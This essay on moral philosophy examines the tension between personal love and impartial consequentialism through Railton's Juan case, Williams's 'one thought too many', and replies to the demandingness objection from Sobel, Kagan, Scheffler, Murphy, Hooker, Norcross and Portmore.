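Juan and his wife Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip to see her. Suppose he knows he would do more good by staying at home and sending the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. He goes to see her anyway. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly. But a man who would have stayed at home and sent the money would have been less devoted to his wife, and might have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his lifetime. Juan should therefore have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly, knowing that he does so.

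Railton softened this verdict by adding that whether to blame Juan is a separate question.

### What might end Juan's devotion

Juan's condition applies to his way of life as a whole, so he does not have to check each act against it. If Linda were drowning beside a surgeon who would go on to save hundreds of lives, Juan would swim to Linda without thinking about the condition, and Railton could approve of his being that kind of man.

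Railton also argued that ordinary love is conditional. A woman can be committed to her husband and to her child for their own sakes, although she cannot put both first if they conflict. Love often depends on character too. If she learned that her husband had been swindling pensioners, she might stop loving him, but that would not show that she had never loved him. Railton therefore challenged critics to explain why Juan's particular condition would ruin his marriage.

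In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argued that the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, whatever the motives within it. Suppose a woman has lunch with a senior colleague every week. She enjoys his company and never thinks about her career while they eat, but it would be strange to call her his friend if she would drop him when he lost his influence.

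The comparison is harsh on Juan, who would leave Linda only to help people in need. But suppose that Linda has a stroke and needs so much care for the next thirty years that he can do little else. With the same effort he could bring clean water to dozens of villages. If his condition ever applies, it should apply now, and he would then have a reason to try to love her less. Linda might well be horrified to learn this, because she had hoped their marriage would survive things like illness. In this case the condition does seem to be one thought too many, even if Juan has never put it into words.

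Railton could answer that a husband who would grow cold towards a sick wife is probably a worse husband to a healthy one, so Juan will do more good if his love has no such limit. That may be true, but the condition would then be gone from the marriage, leaving only a criterion that Juan does not live by. Railton anticipated something like this when he imagined a demon who punishes humanity unless people think like Kantians. He said that consequentialists would then have reason to convert, and perhaps even to erase their theory from human memory. He saw no contradiction, since a theory can be true even if people would do better not to believe it.

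He is right that this does not refute the criterion. But if the best way to reassure Linda is to tell her that Juan's love does not depend on the general good, Williams was right that a loving husband should not make his love conditional on it.

*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, describes another utilitarian reply, which it calls the subsumption strategy. This strategy treats concern for particular people as part of concern for the general good. A utilitarian wants everyone's life to go well, including Linda's, so he can care about her survival for her own sake. This answers the charge that he values her only as a means. However, he cares just as much about the stranger's survival for the stranger's own sake, and Linda presumably wants to matter more to him than a stranger does.

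### The Kantian reply

Kantians also put a moral condition on love, but it rules out different things. In *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), Barbara Herman described someone who sees a stranger late at night, struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and wants to help. A person guided by sympathy alone might help a thief. On Herman's account, a good person can act from sympathy or love, with duty as a limit that stops her if she is about to do wrong. Marcia Baron argued in 1984, in a passage Callcut quotes, that acting from duty involves a condition "always at hand (though not always in one's thoughts)", namely that the dutiful person would not do what she is doing if morality counted against it.

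This condition is much easier to live with than Juan's. It would stop Martin from taking the stranger's lifebelt to give to Ruth. That would hardly insult her, and she may have married him partly because he is not the sort of man who would do it. The condition would not give him a reason to love her less if she fell ill for thirty years, because he would wrong nobody by staying devoted to her. Whether a condition on love is one thought too many seems to depend a good deal on what would trigger it.

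Callcut changes Fried's case so that the husband is the captain of the ship and must choose between his wife and a group of strangers. Callcut thinks it would be wrong for the captain to save his wife, but he finds it neither realistic nor attractive to suppose that a man's devotion goes only as far as morality permits. So even if Herman and Baron have shown that Martin needs no extra thought, love and morality can still conflict.

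David Velleman tried to remove this conflict by arguing that love, like Kantian respect, is a response to a person's value as a rational being. He agreed that the man should save his wife, but because of the couple's commitments to each other, their dependence on each other, and the man's horror of losing her. He said these reasons have nothing essentially to do with love. Callcut finds this implausible, and the objection seems right. A husband who had kept his vows for forty years without any affection would have the same commitments as Martin, but Martin's first reason for saving Ruth is surely that he loves her.

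### The official and the parent

Fried's case favours Williams because one person will die whichever way the man swims, so little counts against saving his wife. A corrupt official is a harder test. Suppose a housing officer has one flat to allocate, and her brother is on the list behind a family that has waited longer. If she gives him the flat and explains that he is her brother, the explanation does not silence comment, because she is admitting favouritism. Before opening the file, she should have asked whether she was permitted to favour him.

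Defenders of Williams can say that the flat is not hers to give and that she took the job on the understanding that she would treat applicants alike, whereas Martin is giving only his own effort. This explanation is good, and it fits Fried's exception for captains. It is also a general principle about when people may be partial. Martin does not have to think of it as he acts, but if he had been the lifeguard on duty, he should have known that his position was different. So even a loving husband seems to need some moral thoughts in reserve, as Herman and Baron maintained.

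Suppose that a mother can save either her own daughter or five other children from drowning, but not both. If nothing else differs, act consequentialism requires her to save the five. The constraint against killing doesn't apply, because she kills nobody either way, but an option to favour her own child would let her save her daughter. If she does, she might also tell the other parents that they would have done the same in her place. This is a kind of impartial justification, and it may persuade them that she has not wronged them. But she saved the girl because it was her daughter, and it would be strange if she had done so because other parents would have done the same.

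Williams's point about motives therefore still holds here, but it does not settle whether she was right to let the five drown. If she could have saved five hundred people on a sinking ferry by closing a valve, "she was my daughter" would be a much weaker answer. The number must matter at some point, and a mother who could not imagine it ever mattering would be frightening. Wolf's view does not require anyone to think that way, since a person can refuse to promise always to put morality first without promising always to put love first.

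Wolf considered a still harder case in *Morality and Partiality* (1992). A woman's son has committed a crime, and if she hides him from the police, an innocent man will go to prison. Wolf thought that impartial morality would condemn hiding him, but doubted that this had to be decisive for a mother whose life was so bound up with her son's. Many readers will sympathize with the woman, and some would do the same. But unlike the stranger in Fried's case, who was already drowning, the innocent man is in danger only because she is protecting her son, so he is entitled to a better justification than her love for her son.

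## The demandingness objection and whether it begs the question

Every plausible morality sometimes costs people something they care about. The mother who may not hide her guilty son at an innocent man's expense loses a great deal, but few people would say that morality therefore asks too much of her. Many philosophers do say this about act consequentialism, because of what it would take from people like Joan. Their argument has this form:

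1. Act consequentialism requires a certain sacrifice, such as Joan's Thursdays and her spare £200 for as long as other people need them more.
2. No true moral theory requires that sacrifice.
3. Therefore act consequentialism is false.

The argument is valid, so a consequentialist has to reject one of the premises. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, David Sobel (2020) illustrates the appeal of the second premise with Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times to free between 70 and 300 people. She had seizures from an old head injury, and there was a reward for her capture. Yet she could probably have made another journey, and she might have freed more people if she had not gone where her family lived. A strict maximizing view therefore implies that she acted wrongly, which seems outrageous.

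Consequentialists can soften this result in many ways, such as by pointing out that people who neglect their friends burn out, or that blaming Tubman would do no good. Such replies may spare Tubman criticism, but most of them leave the theory far more demanding than ordinary morality. Defenders of the objection also want to show that people can live acceptably while doing a tiny fraction of what she did.

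Critics may base their confidence in the second premise on particular cases or on a general standard. White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, imagines a woman who hates her job and has saved enough to leave it and write novels, although she would do more good by staying and giving away most of her salary. Someone may simply be sure that she is free to resign. White calls this objection a "mismatch" between the theory and what morality requires, and it works like any other counterexample. A more ambitious objector claims that she may resign because a morality that forbade it would be too demanding. Critics also attack utilitarianism for permitting serious harm to one person for the sake of small benefits to many, but they don't hold that a morality must in general avoid permitting too much. The demandingness objection, however, is supposed to rest on a general standard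 that morality must not demand too much. Sobel's criticism concerns only this ambitious version.

### What "too much" measures

Philosophers most often measure the sacrifice a moral theory demands by how much well-being is lost. But Joan might be just as happy cooking at the shelter as playing the viola and still mind losing the quartet, because people can reasonably care about a project more than its effect on their well-being would suggest. Following a theory could also leave someone contented but with almost no say in how he lives. Scheffler called this "confinement" and counted it separately.

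The measure of demandingness also depends on the period it covers. Someone can give away a kidney only once, whereas a shelter needs a cook every week, so an objector may care about the total over a lifetime. She may instead care how relentless the demand is. Sobel imagines a "Morality Reduced Weekend", when people could forget the needs of strangers even if they made up for it from Monday to Friday. Julia Wise's weekly allowance gave her some relief of this kind without greatly reducing what she gave.

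Finally, a requirement can be hard to carry out even when it barely reduces a person's well-being. A man who is terrified of flying might lose only a few hours of well-being by flying to see his dying father, but find it almost impossible to board the plane. McElwee (2022) argues in *Cost and psychological difficulty* that this sort of difficulty makes a moral requirement more demanding, apart from any loss of well-being.

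### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

Sobel thinks his criticism works whichever of these measures an objector chooses. In his main case, from *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. If the transplant has the best results overall, act consequentialism requires Joe to give up a kidney, and most people think this is too much to ask.

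Sally can make the same complaint about a morality that lets Joe refuse. Suppose that losing a kidney would cost Joe 10 units of well-being and that dying would cost Sally 100. Consequentialism then costs Joe 10, while the permissive morality costs Sally 100. Yet nobody makes the demandingness objection on Sally's behalf. From this Sobel argues as follows:

1. If only the size of the cost matters, the permissive morality is more demanding on Sally than consequentialism is on Joe.
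2. Consequentialism therefore seems the more demanding theory only to people who give more weight to the costs a theory requires someone to bear than to the costs it permits to befall someone.
3. Anyone who weighs costs in this way has already rejected consequentialism.
4. So the demandingness objection cannot supply the reason for rejecting it.

Sobel concludes that we should reject consequentialism "independently of the Objection or not at all".

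An objector might answer that a "demand" is just something a theory requires. Sobel accepts this usage, but the size of a theory's demands is then little evidence of whether the theory is true, unless losses a theory requires matter more than losses it allows. Measuring demands over a lifetime does not avoid the difficulty. If everyone obeyed act consequentialism, the average person would be at least as well off as under any rival, because the theory aims at the greatest total. It looks worse only if we count what people give and ignore what they receive, which Sobel compares to rejecting a tax code for its high taxes without looking at what the taxes pay for. The free weekend doesn't help either, because starving people are still hungry on weekends.

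Sobel's 2020 paper repeats the case, with Harry in place of Joe, and states more precisely what a successful objection requires. Its defenders must specify which costs count as especially demanding and show why morality should give those costs priority, without assuming some other fault in consequentialism. One candidate is the cost to a person of voluntarily doing what morality requires. But a morality could reduce that cost by requiring others to take people's kidneys by force instead of requiring people to donate them, and this would not make it a better morality. The measure also ignores whether an obligation comes from a promise. A man who has freely promised to help a dozen people may find it costly to keep his word, but he has no grounds to complain that morality demands too much of him.

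The other candidate is any cost that a theory requires someone to bear, whether he must accept it or others must impose it on him. Sobel replies that this is the familiar distinction between causing harm and allowing it, applied to theories instead of people. He also suspects that an objection that gives priority to the costs of people who can help may merely protect the privileged. But his conclusion is slightly more open than it was in 2007, since he grants that someone may yet find a persuasive version of the objection and says that philosophers "may be in the infancy" of understanding it.

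### Kagan's challenge to options

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan had made a related point in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). People who believe in options usually justify them by the sacrifice the agent would otherwise have to make. They say Daniel may keep his savings because giving them up would be too great a sacrifice. But constraints can require equally large sacrifices. Suppose that Daniel has a drum of solvent to get rid of. Safe disposal costs $4,500, and if he pours the solvent down the drain instead, it will poison a child. Everyone agrees that he must pay. Kagan asks why, if $4,500 is too much to ask of Daniel when he could save a child through a charity, it is not too much to ask here.

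If avoiding a sacrifice were enough to justify allowing harm, it would also be enough to justify doing harm. Scheffler had proposed that people may give extra weight to their own interests, and Kagan objected that this would let them harm others to serve those interests. Someone who wants to permit only allowing harm therefore needs a separate reason why people must not cause it. Sobel adds that Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, even though she will die without it. Defenders of the demandingness objection overwhelmingly accept that morality can require this much of her.

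Kagan is right that the size of a loss cannot by itself explain when people may refuse to bear it. But size is part of the explanation, so Sobel goes too far when he says that concerns about it are "merely along for the ride". Most people think Joe may keep his kidney even if Sally will die without it. If one strand of his hair could cure her, nearly everyone would say that he must give it to her. In both cases a permissive morality would allow her to die, and a stricter one would require Joe to help. Only the size of Joe's loss has changed, so it must help explain why the verdicts differ. Anyone who relied only on the distinction between losses that morality requires and losses that it permits would have to let him keep his hair too.

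### Whether the intuitions can be trusted

Consequentialists can also ask where people's confidence in the second premise comes from. Braddock (2013) argues in *Defusing the demandingness objection* that the causes of our intuitions about demands are unreliable, so we are not justified in holding them. A familiar explanation of this kind, which Sobel mentions but does not rely on, is that these intuitions come from unrecognized self-interest. Singer's principle would require Daniel to give away most of his income, so he has a strong motive to find it unreasonable.

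Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, offers evidence from neuroscience. Participants in a well-known set of experiments were more willing to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person than by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Brain scans suggested that the thought of pushing him engaged their emotions more. Tedesco infers that moral intuitions may be little more than "evolutionary residue" and should not support a theory without further scrutiny.

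He needs this conclusion because Sobel's challenge can itself seem to beg the question. Sobel asks objectors to justify the distinction between required and permitted costs. Kagan would ask the same, since he rejects "dangling distinctions", which only intuition supports. But the philosopher Brad Hooker holds that moral theory has to begin with convictions that are credible in themselves. On his view, an objector may not owe Sobel any further justification.

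The brain scans do little to settle this, because they concern judgements about pushing a man off a bridge, not about giving up a kidney or a free evening. If emotion discredits an intuition, it also discredits our judgement about the child in Singer's pond. A consequentialist who gave up all such judgements would still need a reason to think everyone's good counts equally, and that conviction has a biological and cultural history too. Braddock's argument may prove too much in the same way, and he himself says it could be used against other positions.

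A narrower suspicion, that people should distrust their moral judgements when they stand to gain from them, is more plausible. It gives Daniel strong reason to doubt that he may replace his car every third year, but almost no reason to doubt that he must wade into a pond to rescue someone. The suspicion can also be tested. If people who need a kidney agree that strangers may keep theirs, self-interest does not explain the judgement.

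*Care and demandingness*, an essay cross-posted from the blog Hands and Cities, raises a different doubt. Nobody treats the burden of acting on a belief about ordinary facts as evidence against it. If a new roof would take all of a family's savings, that is no reason to think the old one is sound. The comparison works well against anyone who infers that a child's life must matter less because saving it demands so much. But the essay allows that, on some accounts, obligation may differ from ordinary facts. When people call an act obligatory, they may partly mean that they can hold one another to it and blame those who refuse. Whether it is fair to blame someone can depend on how much he would have had to give up.

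### Why Joe's costs might count differently

Brian McElwee bases his defence of the objection on blame. In *Demandingness objections in ethics*, a talk at Cambridge, McElwee (2013) separates a theory's ranking of acts from its account of which acts are obligatory. Giving Sally a kidney could be the best thing Joe can do without it being wrong for him to refuse. The objection then counts only against the claim that people must always do what is best. In the paper *Impartial Reasons, Moral Demands*, McElwee argues that a theory could ground every reason for action impartially and still avoid being too demanding.

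This offers an answer to Sobel. If Joe is required to donate, he has to act, and other people may resent him if he doesn't. Sally may suffer far more, but nobody is asking her to act. So when we decide how much a person must do to avoid blame, we have to consider how much he would sacrifice by doing it, and we can do so without thinking that Joe's well-being matters more than Sally's. McElwee holds that an account of moral demands should reflect the resentment and guilt people spontaneously feel, and how altruistic they typically are. In a later article with the same title as the talk, McElwee (2017) aims to show both that the objection is independent of other objections and that people can raise it without valuing the comfortable above the poor.

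White argues that typical motivation is a bad guide to duty. What people are willing to sacrifice depends partly on what they already believe they ought to do, and partly on an upbringing and institutions that a moral theory should give us grounds to criticize. Most people find it very hard to disobey someone in authority, but this does not make it permissible to carry out evil orders. The criticism seems right, and it applies to helping as well as to harming. In a society where hardly anyone would stop for an injured stranger of another caste, it would still be wrong to walk past him. McElwee can explain why we consider the agent's sacrifice, but we can't infer from existing levels of altruism how great a sacrifice can be required.

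McElwee's later work on psychological difficulty explains the difference between Joe and Sally even more directly, since Sally does not have to bring herself to die. He also uses difficulty to explain why people are permitted to favour themselves and those they love. A mother would find it extraordinarily hard to swim past her daughter to reach five strangers, and not only because of the well-being she would lose.

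However, difficulty often seems to excuse people without making their conduct permissible. A man who is too frightened of water to wade into the pond may deserve no blame, but he still ought to have done it. Difficulty can also change when the cost doesn't. If Daniel has his donations taken out of his salary before he sees it, giving becomes much easier, though it costs him exactly as much as before. If difficulty set the limit of his duty, he would owe more simply because he had changed how he pays.

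In *Dimensions of Demandingness*, Fiona Woollard (2016) accepts that objectors treat some kinds of cost differently from others. She discusses three sets of such cases and argues that each has an explanation, but that no single dimension of demandingness covers them all. On her account, a theory is too demanding if it requires more than we can reasonably expect. Sobel quotes her view that it should generally be "reasonable to expect an agent to choose to conform" to morality. This is another reason to consider Joe's costs, because he has to choose whether to donate.

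Sobel considers this the best reply to some of his worries, but he thinks it relies on a particular view of what people have reason to do. If Joe has most reason to save a life at a moderate sacrifice to himself, it is reasonable to expect him to do it. If he has most reason to keep his kidney, he might conclude that he has good reason to do wrong, rather than that keeping it is right. Sobel also returns to Sally, who must not steal a kidney even to save her own life. To explain why the threat to her life does not excuse the theft, Woollard would apparently have to say that the reasons against causing a loss are stronger than the reasons to prevent one.

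That addition would be damaging if burdens were supposed to explain everything. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks that the burden of helping limits the duty to help, while a separate constraint forbids stealing organs. But she still has to defend the constraint, and Sobel is right that a consequentialist will reject it.

Other philosophers have tried to justify the distinction between required and permitted burdens directly. Liam Murphy, who like Sobel rejects the demandingness objection, thought that we should not count what a theory merely permits among its demands, because acting on a permission is not complying with the theory. Sobel replies by imagining a morality just like the ordinary one except that everyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It doesn't require anyone to hurt him, but he would surely have a complaint against it.

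White suggests that the real burden is responsibility, and that the loss of well-being is "a red herring". A person is answerable for something, in his sense, if others can properly ask her to justify it. When a swimmer drowns because nobody was watching, the lifeguard has to account for the death, but the people sunbathing nearby do not. Act utilitarianism in effect makes everyone answerable, as the lifeguard is, for every harm they could prevent. On this account, Sally has no matching complaint because a permissive morality may leave her to die but does not make her answerable for anyone else. But White's proposal is close to Williams's complaint about negative responsibility, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that Joe should have to answer for Sally's death.

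*Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (Cullity 2009) discusses a kind of argument that would not need to start from such a distinction. But Brand-Ballard's objection to Cullity's argument about the drowning man's friendships still stands.

### Fixed limits and sufficient reasons

York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, distinguishes two claims an objector might be making. A cost-based objection is that no true morality can require more than a certain amount of sacrifice, whatever the reasons. A reasons-based objection is that a sacrifice is too large for the particular reasons offered.

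York argues against fixed limits on what morality can demand with the example of a village whose inhabitants take turns to keep watch at night. The guard's job is to blow a horn if attackers come, which will draw them towards her and may get her killed. She must still blow it, because she agreed to, she is safer because others do the same on other nights, and the whole village depends on her.

A defender of fixed limits could reply that attacks are rare, and that we should judge a morality by how much it generally demands of people. York supposes instead that attacks come every few nights, and the guard's duty still seems to remain. If the defender appeals to how demanding a morality would be across all possible worlds, York answers that nobody can work that out. The argument hardly needs this last step, because parents in the European famine of 1315–17 had extremely demanding duties to their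 children under ordinary morality.

But the guard made an agreement, and parents have a special duty to their children, so someone could still hold that there is a fixed limit on what people owe to strangers. The problem, as White shows, is that beyond such a limit it would not matter how badly off other people were or how much good one could do for them. If giving up a kidney were beyond the limit, Joe could refuse even if his kidney would somehow save a million people.

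If the limit rises with other people's needs, an objector has to compare particular losses and gains. York gives an easy example: a theory would be too demanding if it required a man to die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte. Nobody here is in Sally's position, because going without a latte is a far smaller loss than dying. But the objector has to deny that many tiny benefits can add up to more than a life, which is a separate disagreement with consequentialism.

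The comparison is less favorable to affluent people. White points out that they would have to say that another person's need for life-saving medicine is not a good enough reason to go without new shoes, and few people will find that convincing. Considering a whole lifetime doesn't help their case much, because the benefits add up along with the sacrifices. Forty years of giving up so much would take a great deal from Daniel, but it would also save hundreds of children.

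The reasons-based objection still stands, but it settles less than its defenders hoped. York acknowledges that even a maximizing utilitarian can accept it, because such a utilitarian thinks the greater good is always a sufficient reason. To use it against the utilitarian, an objector must claim that people have some special authority over their own bodies, time and projects, which a somewhat greater benefit to a stranger does not override. Sobel has shown that this claim needs support of its own. For someone who has not already accepted consequentialism, the conviction that Joe may keep his kidney provides some support, just as a counterexample counts against any other theory. But it gives Daniel no comparable excuse for buying a newer car he hardly values.

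## Theories that limit what morality can require

A theory on which Joe may refuse Sally a kidney but not a hair needs a way to set the limit between the two. Philosophers have proposed several, most of which keep the consequentialist's impartial ranking of outcomes but change what a person must do in light of it.

One case helps to compare these theories. Joan is walking along a canal to her rehearsal when she sees two small children drowning, some way apart. A jogger has stopped on the same bank. Each adult could save one child but would lose 5 units of well-being through cold, bruises and a lost evening, while a child who drowns will lose 100. The jogger looks at the water and walks away. Joan still has time to save both children, but she will lose another 5 units if she rescues the second. Act consequentialism requires her to save both, and would require the second rescue even if she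 would lose 90 units by it.

### Scheffler's multiplier

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits a person to give her own interests up to M times as much weight as other people's, where M is some fixed number. She may decline the best act unless others would lose more than M times what she would lose by doing it.

Suppose that M is 10 and that Joan loses 5 units of good if she misses a rehearsal to cook at the shelter. She may then go to rehearsal as long as other people lose no more than 50 units by it. On an ordinary Thursday her cooking would do them 40 units of good, so she may go to rehearsal, although act consequentialism would require her to cook. On a freezing night, when every bed is full, her cooking would do 60 units of good, so she must cook. At the canal she must save both children, because she would lose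 5 units by the second rescue and the child would gain 100.

If Joan still chooses to cook on an ordinary Thursday, her choice would be supererogatory. Scheffler wanted to protect people's integrity, so he rejected a simpler rule that would let them do anything they liked half the time and require them to maximize the good the other half. That rule would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and it would put no limits on what the egoist did.

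With M at 10, Joe may keep his kidney, since losing it would harm him by 10 and dying would harm Sally exactly ten times as much. Joan need not die to save ten strangers, but she would have to die to save eleven. Scheffler did not try to say how large M should be, or whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

The prerogative gives Daniel less relief than one might expect. If a child's life is worth 100, he must make every gift that saves a child as long as he would lose less than 10, the amount Joe would lose with his kidney. He will probably have to give up his piano lessons. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997), a paper in *Utilitas*, sketches a prerogative without this fixed ratio between what a person loses and what others must stand to gain.

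Kagan made a more basic objection in his 1984 review essay *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*. Scheffler had argued that people naturally care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and that a prerogative is one rational way for a moral theory to take account of this. Kagan agreed that a theory should recognize how much people suffer when they abandon their projects, but he thought a consequentialist could do that by counting the suffering. He could not see why the fact that people seldom promote the general good should make it permissible not to.

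### An uncle worth $10,000

Kagan's best-known objection is that the same arithmetic permits people to harm one another. Suppose that a younger violist is about to take Joan's place in the quartet, which is worth 5 to Joan. Joan could keep it by loosening a stair so that her rival falls and breaks a wrist, a loss of 40 for the rival. The prerogative multiplies Joan's 5 by ten, and since 50 is more than 40, it permits her to do this. The formula includes the size of other people's losses, but not whether Joan causes them or fails to prevent them.

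In Kagan's example, a man kills his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Lowering M would not solve the problem. Most people think nobody has to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and any M high enough to let a man keep his $10,000 will also let him kill for the same sum. Kagan noted that a constraint against harming would block this result, but Scheffler had rejected such constraints. He thought it paradoxical to forbid a harmful act even when it would prevent several others like it.

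In an essay added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replied that the costs to the agent differ even though the sums are equal. A man who gives away $10,000 simply loses it. A man who declines to murder his uncle forgoes the money but also avoids fear, shame, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so he is arguably better off. This argument works for most people. It is less convincing for a murderer who has no conscience and is sure that nobody will catch him, though Scheffler doubted that even he would really benefit from the killing.

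He also pointed out that a world in which people regularly killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they regularly failed to help strangers. But no single murder has the consequences of regular killing, and the prerogative applies to each act separately.

Scheffler's more direct answer was to change the prerogative, so that people may favour themselves only if they do not harm others in doing so. He had held this view in his doctoral dissertation but dropped it because he thought that any reason for this limit would also support a general constraint against harming. He later rejected that argument. Rules against harm are easier to teach and obey than rules that require people to prevent it, and they fit our ordinary sense of what a person is responsible for. These reasons support limiting what people may do for their own ends, but they do not show that it is wrong to harm someone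 when the results would be best.

The new version protects the violist's wrist, and it protects the uncle from a nephew who wants the money for himself. It would not protect the uncle from a nephew who planned to give the $10,000 to GiveWell's charities, where it would save about two children, if the nephew had no option with better results. Anyone who thinks this killing would also be wrong needs a constraint as well as a prerogative.

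### Fair shares

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argued that complaints about excessive demands do little more than affirm the status quo. He thought utilitarianism goes wrong in a different way, by unfairly asking those who obey it to make up for those who don't. His cooperative principle of beneficence never requires a person to sacrifice more than she would if everyone were complying. If Joan has saved one child from a canal and a jogger won't save the second, the principle doesn't require Joan to go back in and do the jogger's share. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," Murphy writes, in a passage quoted in *Give Till It Hurts?*, an essay on his view.

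Suppose Daniel and nine other surveyors could together protect a district from malaria for $6,000 a year, and every dollar does some good. If all ten contribute equally, Daniel pays $600. If the other nine refuse, Murphy would still ask him for only $600, while act consequentialism would require him to keep paying, up to the whole $6,000, as long as stopping would hurt the people in the district more than paying hurts him.

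However, when nobody else can help, one person's share is the whole task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that if two people are drowning and only you can save them, the principle does not excuse you from saving them, even if you would die doing so.

At the canal the principle seems far too lenient. Had the jogger done his part, Joan would have saved one child at a cost of 5. That is her fair share, so once she has saved one child, the principle allows her to leave the other to drown. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar case in which two people could save a third for $20. If one of them refuses to pay his $10, the principle implies that the other has no duty to spend $20 to save the third.

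*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that although Joan has a fair complaint against the jogger, it's hard to see how she can hold it against the child. If it is unfair for Joan to suffer because someone else behaved badly, it is also unfair for the child, who will suffer much more.

A supporter of Murphy could apply the principle only to charity and treat emergencies under a separate, stronger duty of rescue. Some philosophers accept such a duty for other reasons. They think, for example, that a person on her way to make a donation that would save two lives should stop to save one drowning child, even if her donation then comes too late. Separating rescue from charity would give the right answer in the canal case. But the objection applies to charity as well, since a child who catches malaria because nine surveyors kept their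 money is no more to blame for their failure than the second child is for the jogger's.

### Rules that most people could learn

The philosopher Brad Hooker also starts from a world in which nearly everyone does their part, but he uses it to choose rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule consequentialism says an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose internalization by a large majority of people, perhaps 90 per cent, would have the best consequences. People who internalize a rule are disposed to follow it and to feel guilty when they don't.

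The limit on sacrifice comes largely from the difficulty of getting people to accept a more demanding rule. Teaching every child to give until another gift would hurt the giver as much as it helped the recipient would take enormous effort and cause a great deal of guilt, and many people would still disobey. A milder rule might therefore do more good overall. Hooker thought the best rules would require people to help those in great need even when their sacrifices added up to a significant amount over a lifetime, but would not require them to keep giving without end. Daniel is therefore allowed to reason aggregatively, in Cullity's terms, by counting what he has already given when deciding whether he must give more.

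The best rule might not be so mild. Suppose people would obey a rule to give 30 per cent of their income only three years out of ten, but would obey a 10 per cent rule eight years out of ten. Over a decade, the harder rule would raise an average of 9 per cent of income and the easier one 8 per cent. The harder rule would be better unless the extra guilt and effort outweighed the difference, and nobody knows whether they would.

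Rules that work well when nearly everyone follows them can also fail badly when few people do. If nearly everyone followed the rule "save the child nearest to you", both children at the canal would live, but only Joan is following it, so one will drown. Hooker therefore included a rule that people must prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules when they conflict. Under this rule, Joan must go back for the second child, and a society could teach her to do so with very little effort.

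But millions of young children die every year from preventable causes, which looks like a disaster too. If the clause covers their deaths, Daniel may have to give almost as much as Cullity's Extreme Demand requires. Hooker can reply that people must also be able to learn the disaster clause, so it cannot require unlimited sacrifice. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the limit on Daniel's duty depend on how easily a whole society could learn to give more. If a new method of moral education made generosity easy to teach, he would owe much more money, even if he hadn't been taught that way and nothing in his life had changed.

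### Less than the best, or no requirement at all

A satisficing theory lowers the standard directly. Michael Slote, an American philosopher, defended the idea in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions. In the first, a person has no duty to improve a situation in which people already have reasonably good lives. In the second, she has to make only a reasonable fraction, such as two-thirds, of the greatest improvement she could.

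If Joan saves one of the two children, she does half as much good as she could. A two-thirds standard therefore requires her to save both, while a one-half standard would let her leave after the first, even if the second had drifted to the bank and she only had to hold out a hand.

Joan would also be allowed to prevent good for no reason. Suppose six children are drifting towards a net that will catch them all. If she need only bring about an outcome two-thirds as good as the best one available, she may cut a hole in the net and let two of them die, even though she gains nothing by it, because four will survive. A constraint against harming would rule this out, but it would not require her to press a button that saved two extra children, even if she could do so without sacrificing anything.

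Both results arise because satisficing ignores how much the agent must sacrifice. It can therefore require people to give up their lives, even though it excuses them from helping when they would lose nothing by it. Someone who could save six people by dying may not have to save all six, but if she could instead save exactly four of them by dying, a two-thirds standard requires her to save at least four.

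The philosopher Alastair Norcross takes the difficulty of choosing a standard as a reason to reject basic moral requirements altogether. If people had a duty to give 10 per cent of their income, giving 10 per cent instead of 9 would be the difference between acting rightly and wrongly, while giving 11 instead of 10 would merely be generous, although the two increases do about the same amount of good. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), he defends a scalar consequentialism on which acts are better or worse than one another and, at the basic level, there is no further fact about which of them a person must do.

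At the canal, then, saving both children is better than saving one, which is better than saving neither. The theory requires no sacrifice, so it cannot require too much. But Norcross also cannot condemn the jogger as most people would. He can say that the jogger did something much worse than he could have done, and that blaming people like him has good effects. He also allows that speakers may call an act "right" relative to a standard set by their conversation. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, grants that a scalar consequentialist could presumably go further and do away with rightness.

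This answers the demandingness objection logically, since the objection applies only to theories that impose requirements. Whether it would comfort Daniel is less clear. If he asks whether he has given enough, Norcross can only tell him that the next gift would be better than keeping the money. Nor does this answer Wolf's complaint about the moral saint, because the life that does the most good still ranks highest.

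### Two rankings of the same acts

Douglas Portmore's theory allows for both duties and options by ranking a person's acts twice. One ranking reflects only her moral reasons, and the other reflects all her reasons, including her own interests. An act is wrong if some alternative ranks above it both times, and otherwise it is permissible.

On Joan's ordinary Thursday, cooking at the shelter ranks above rehearsing morally. Once her love of music also counts, she may have at least as much reason to rehearse. If so, cooking does not come first on both rankings, and she is permitted to rehearse. She is also permitted to cook, since nothing ranks above cooking morally. At the canal, saving both children comes first on the moral ranking and almost certainly on the other, because avoiding a second soaking is a weak reason to let a child die. Saving only one child is therefore wrong.

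Portmore does not have to choose a number like M, but what his theory requires depends on how much reason people have to favour themselves. Singer would say that Joan has more reason, all things considered, to cook, and if he is right she must cook. Portmore's theory explains how a limit on morality could work, but not where the limit is. Likewise, killing the uncle is wrong only if the nephew has more reason overall to leave him alive, as Portmore would insist he does.

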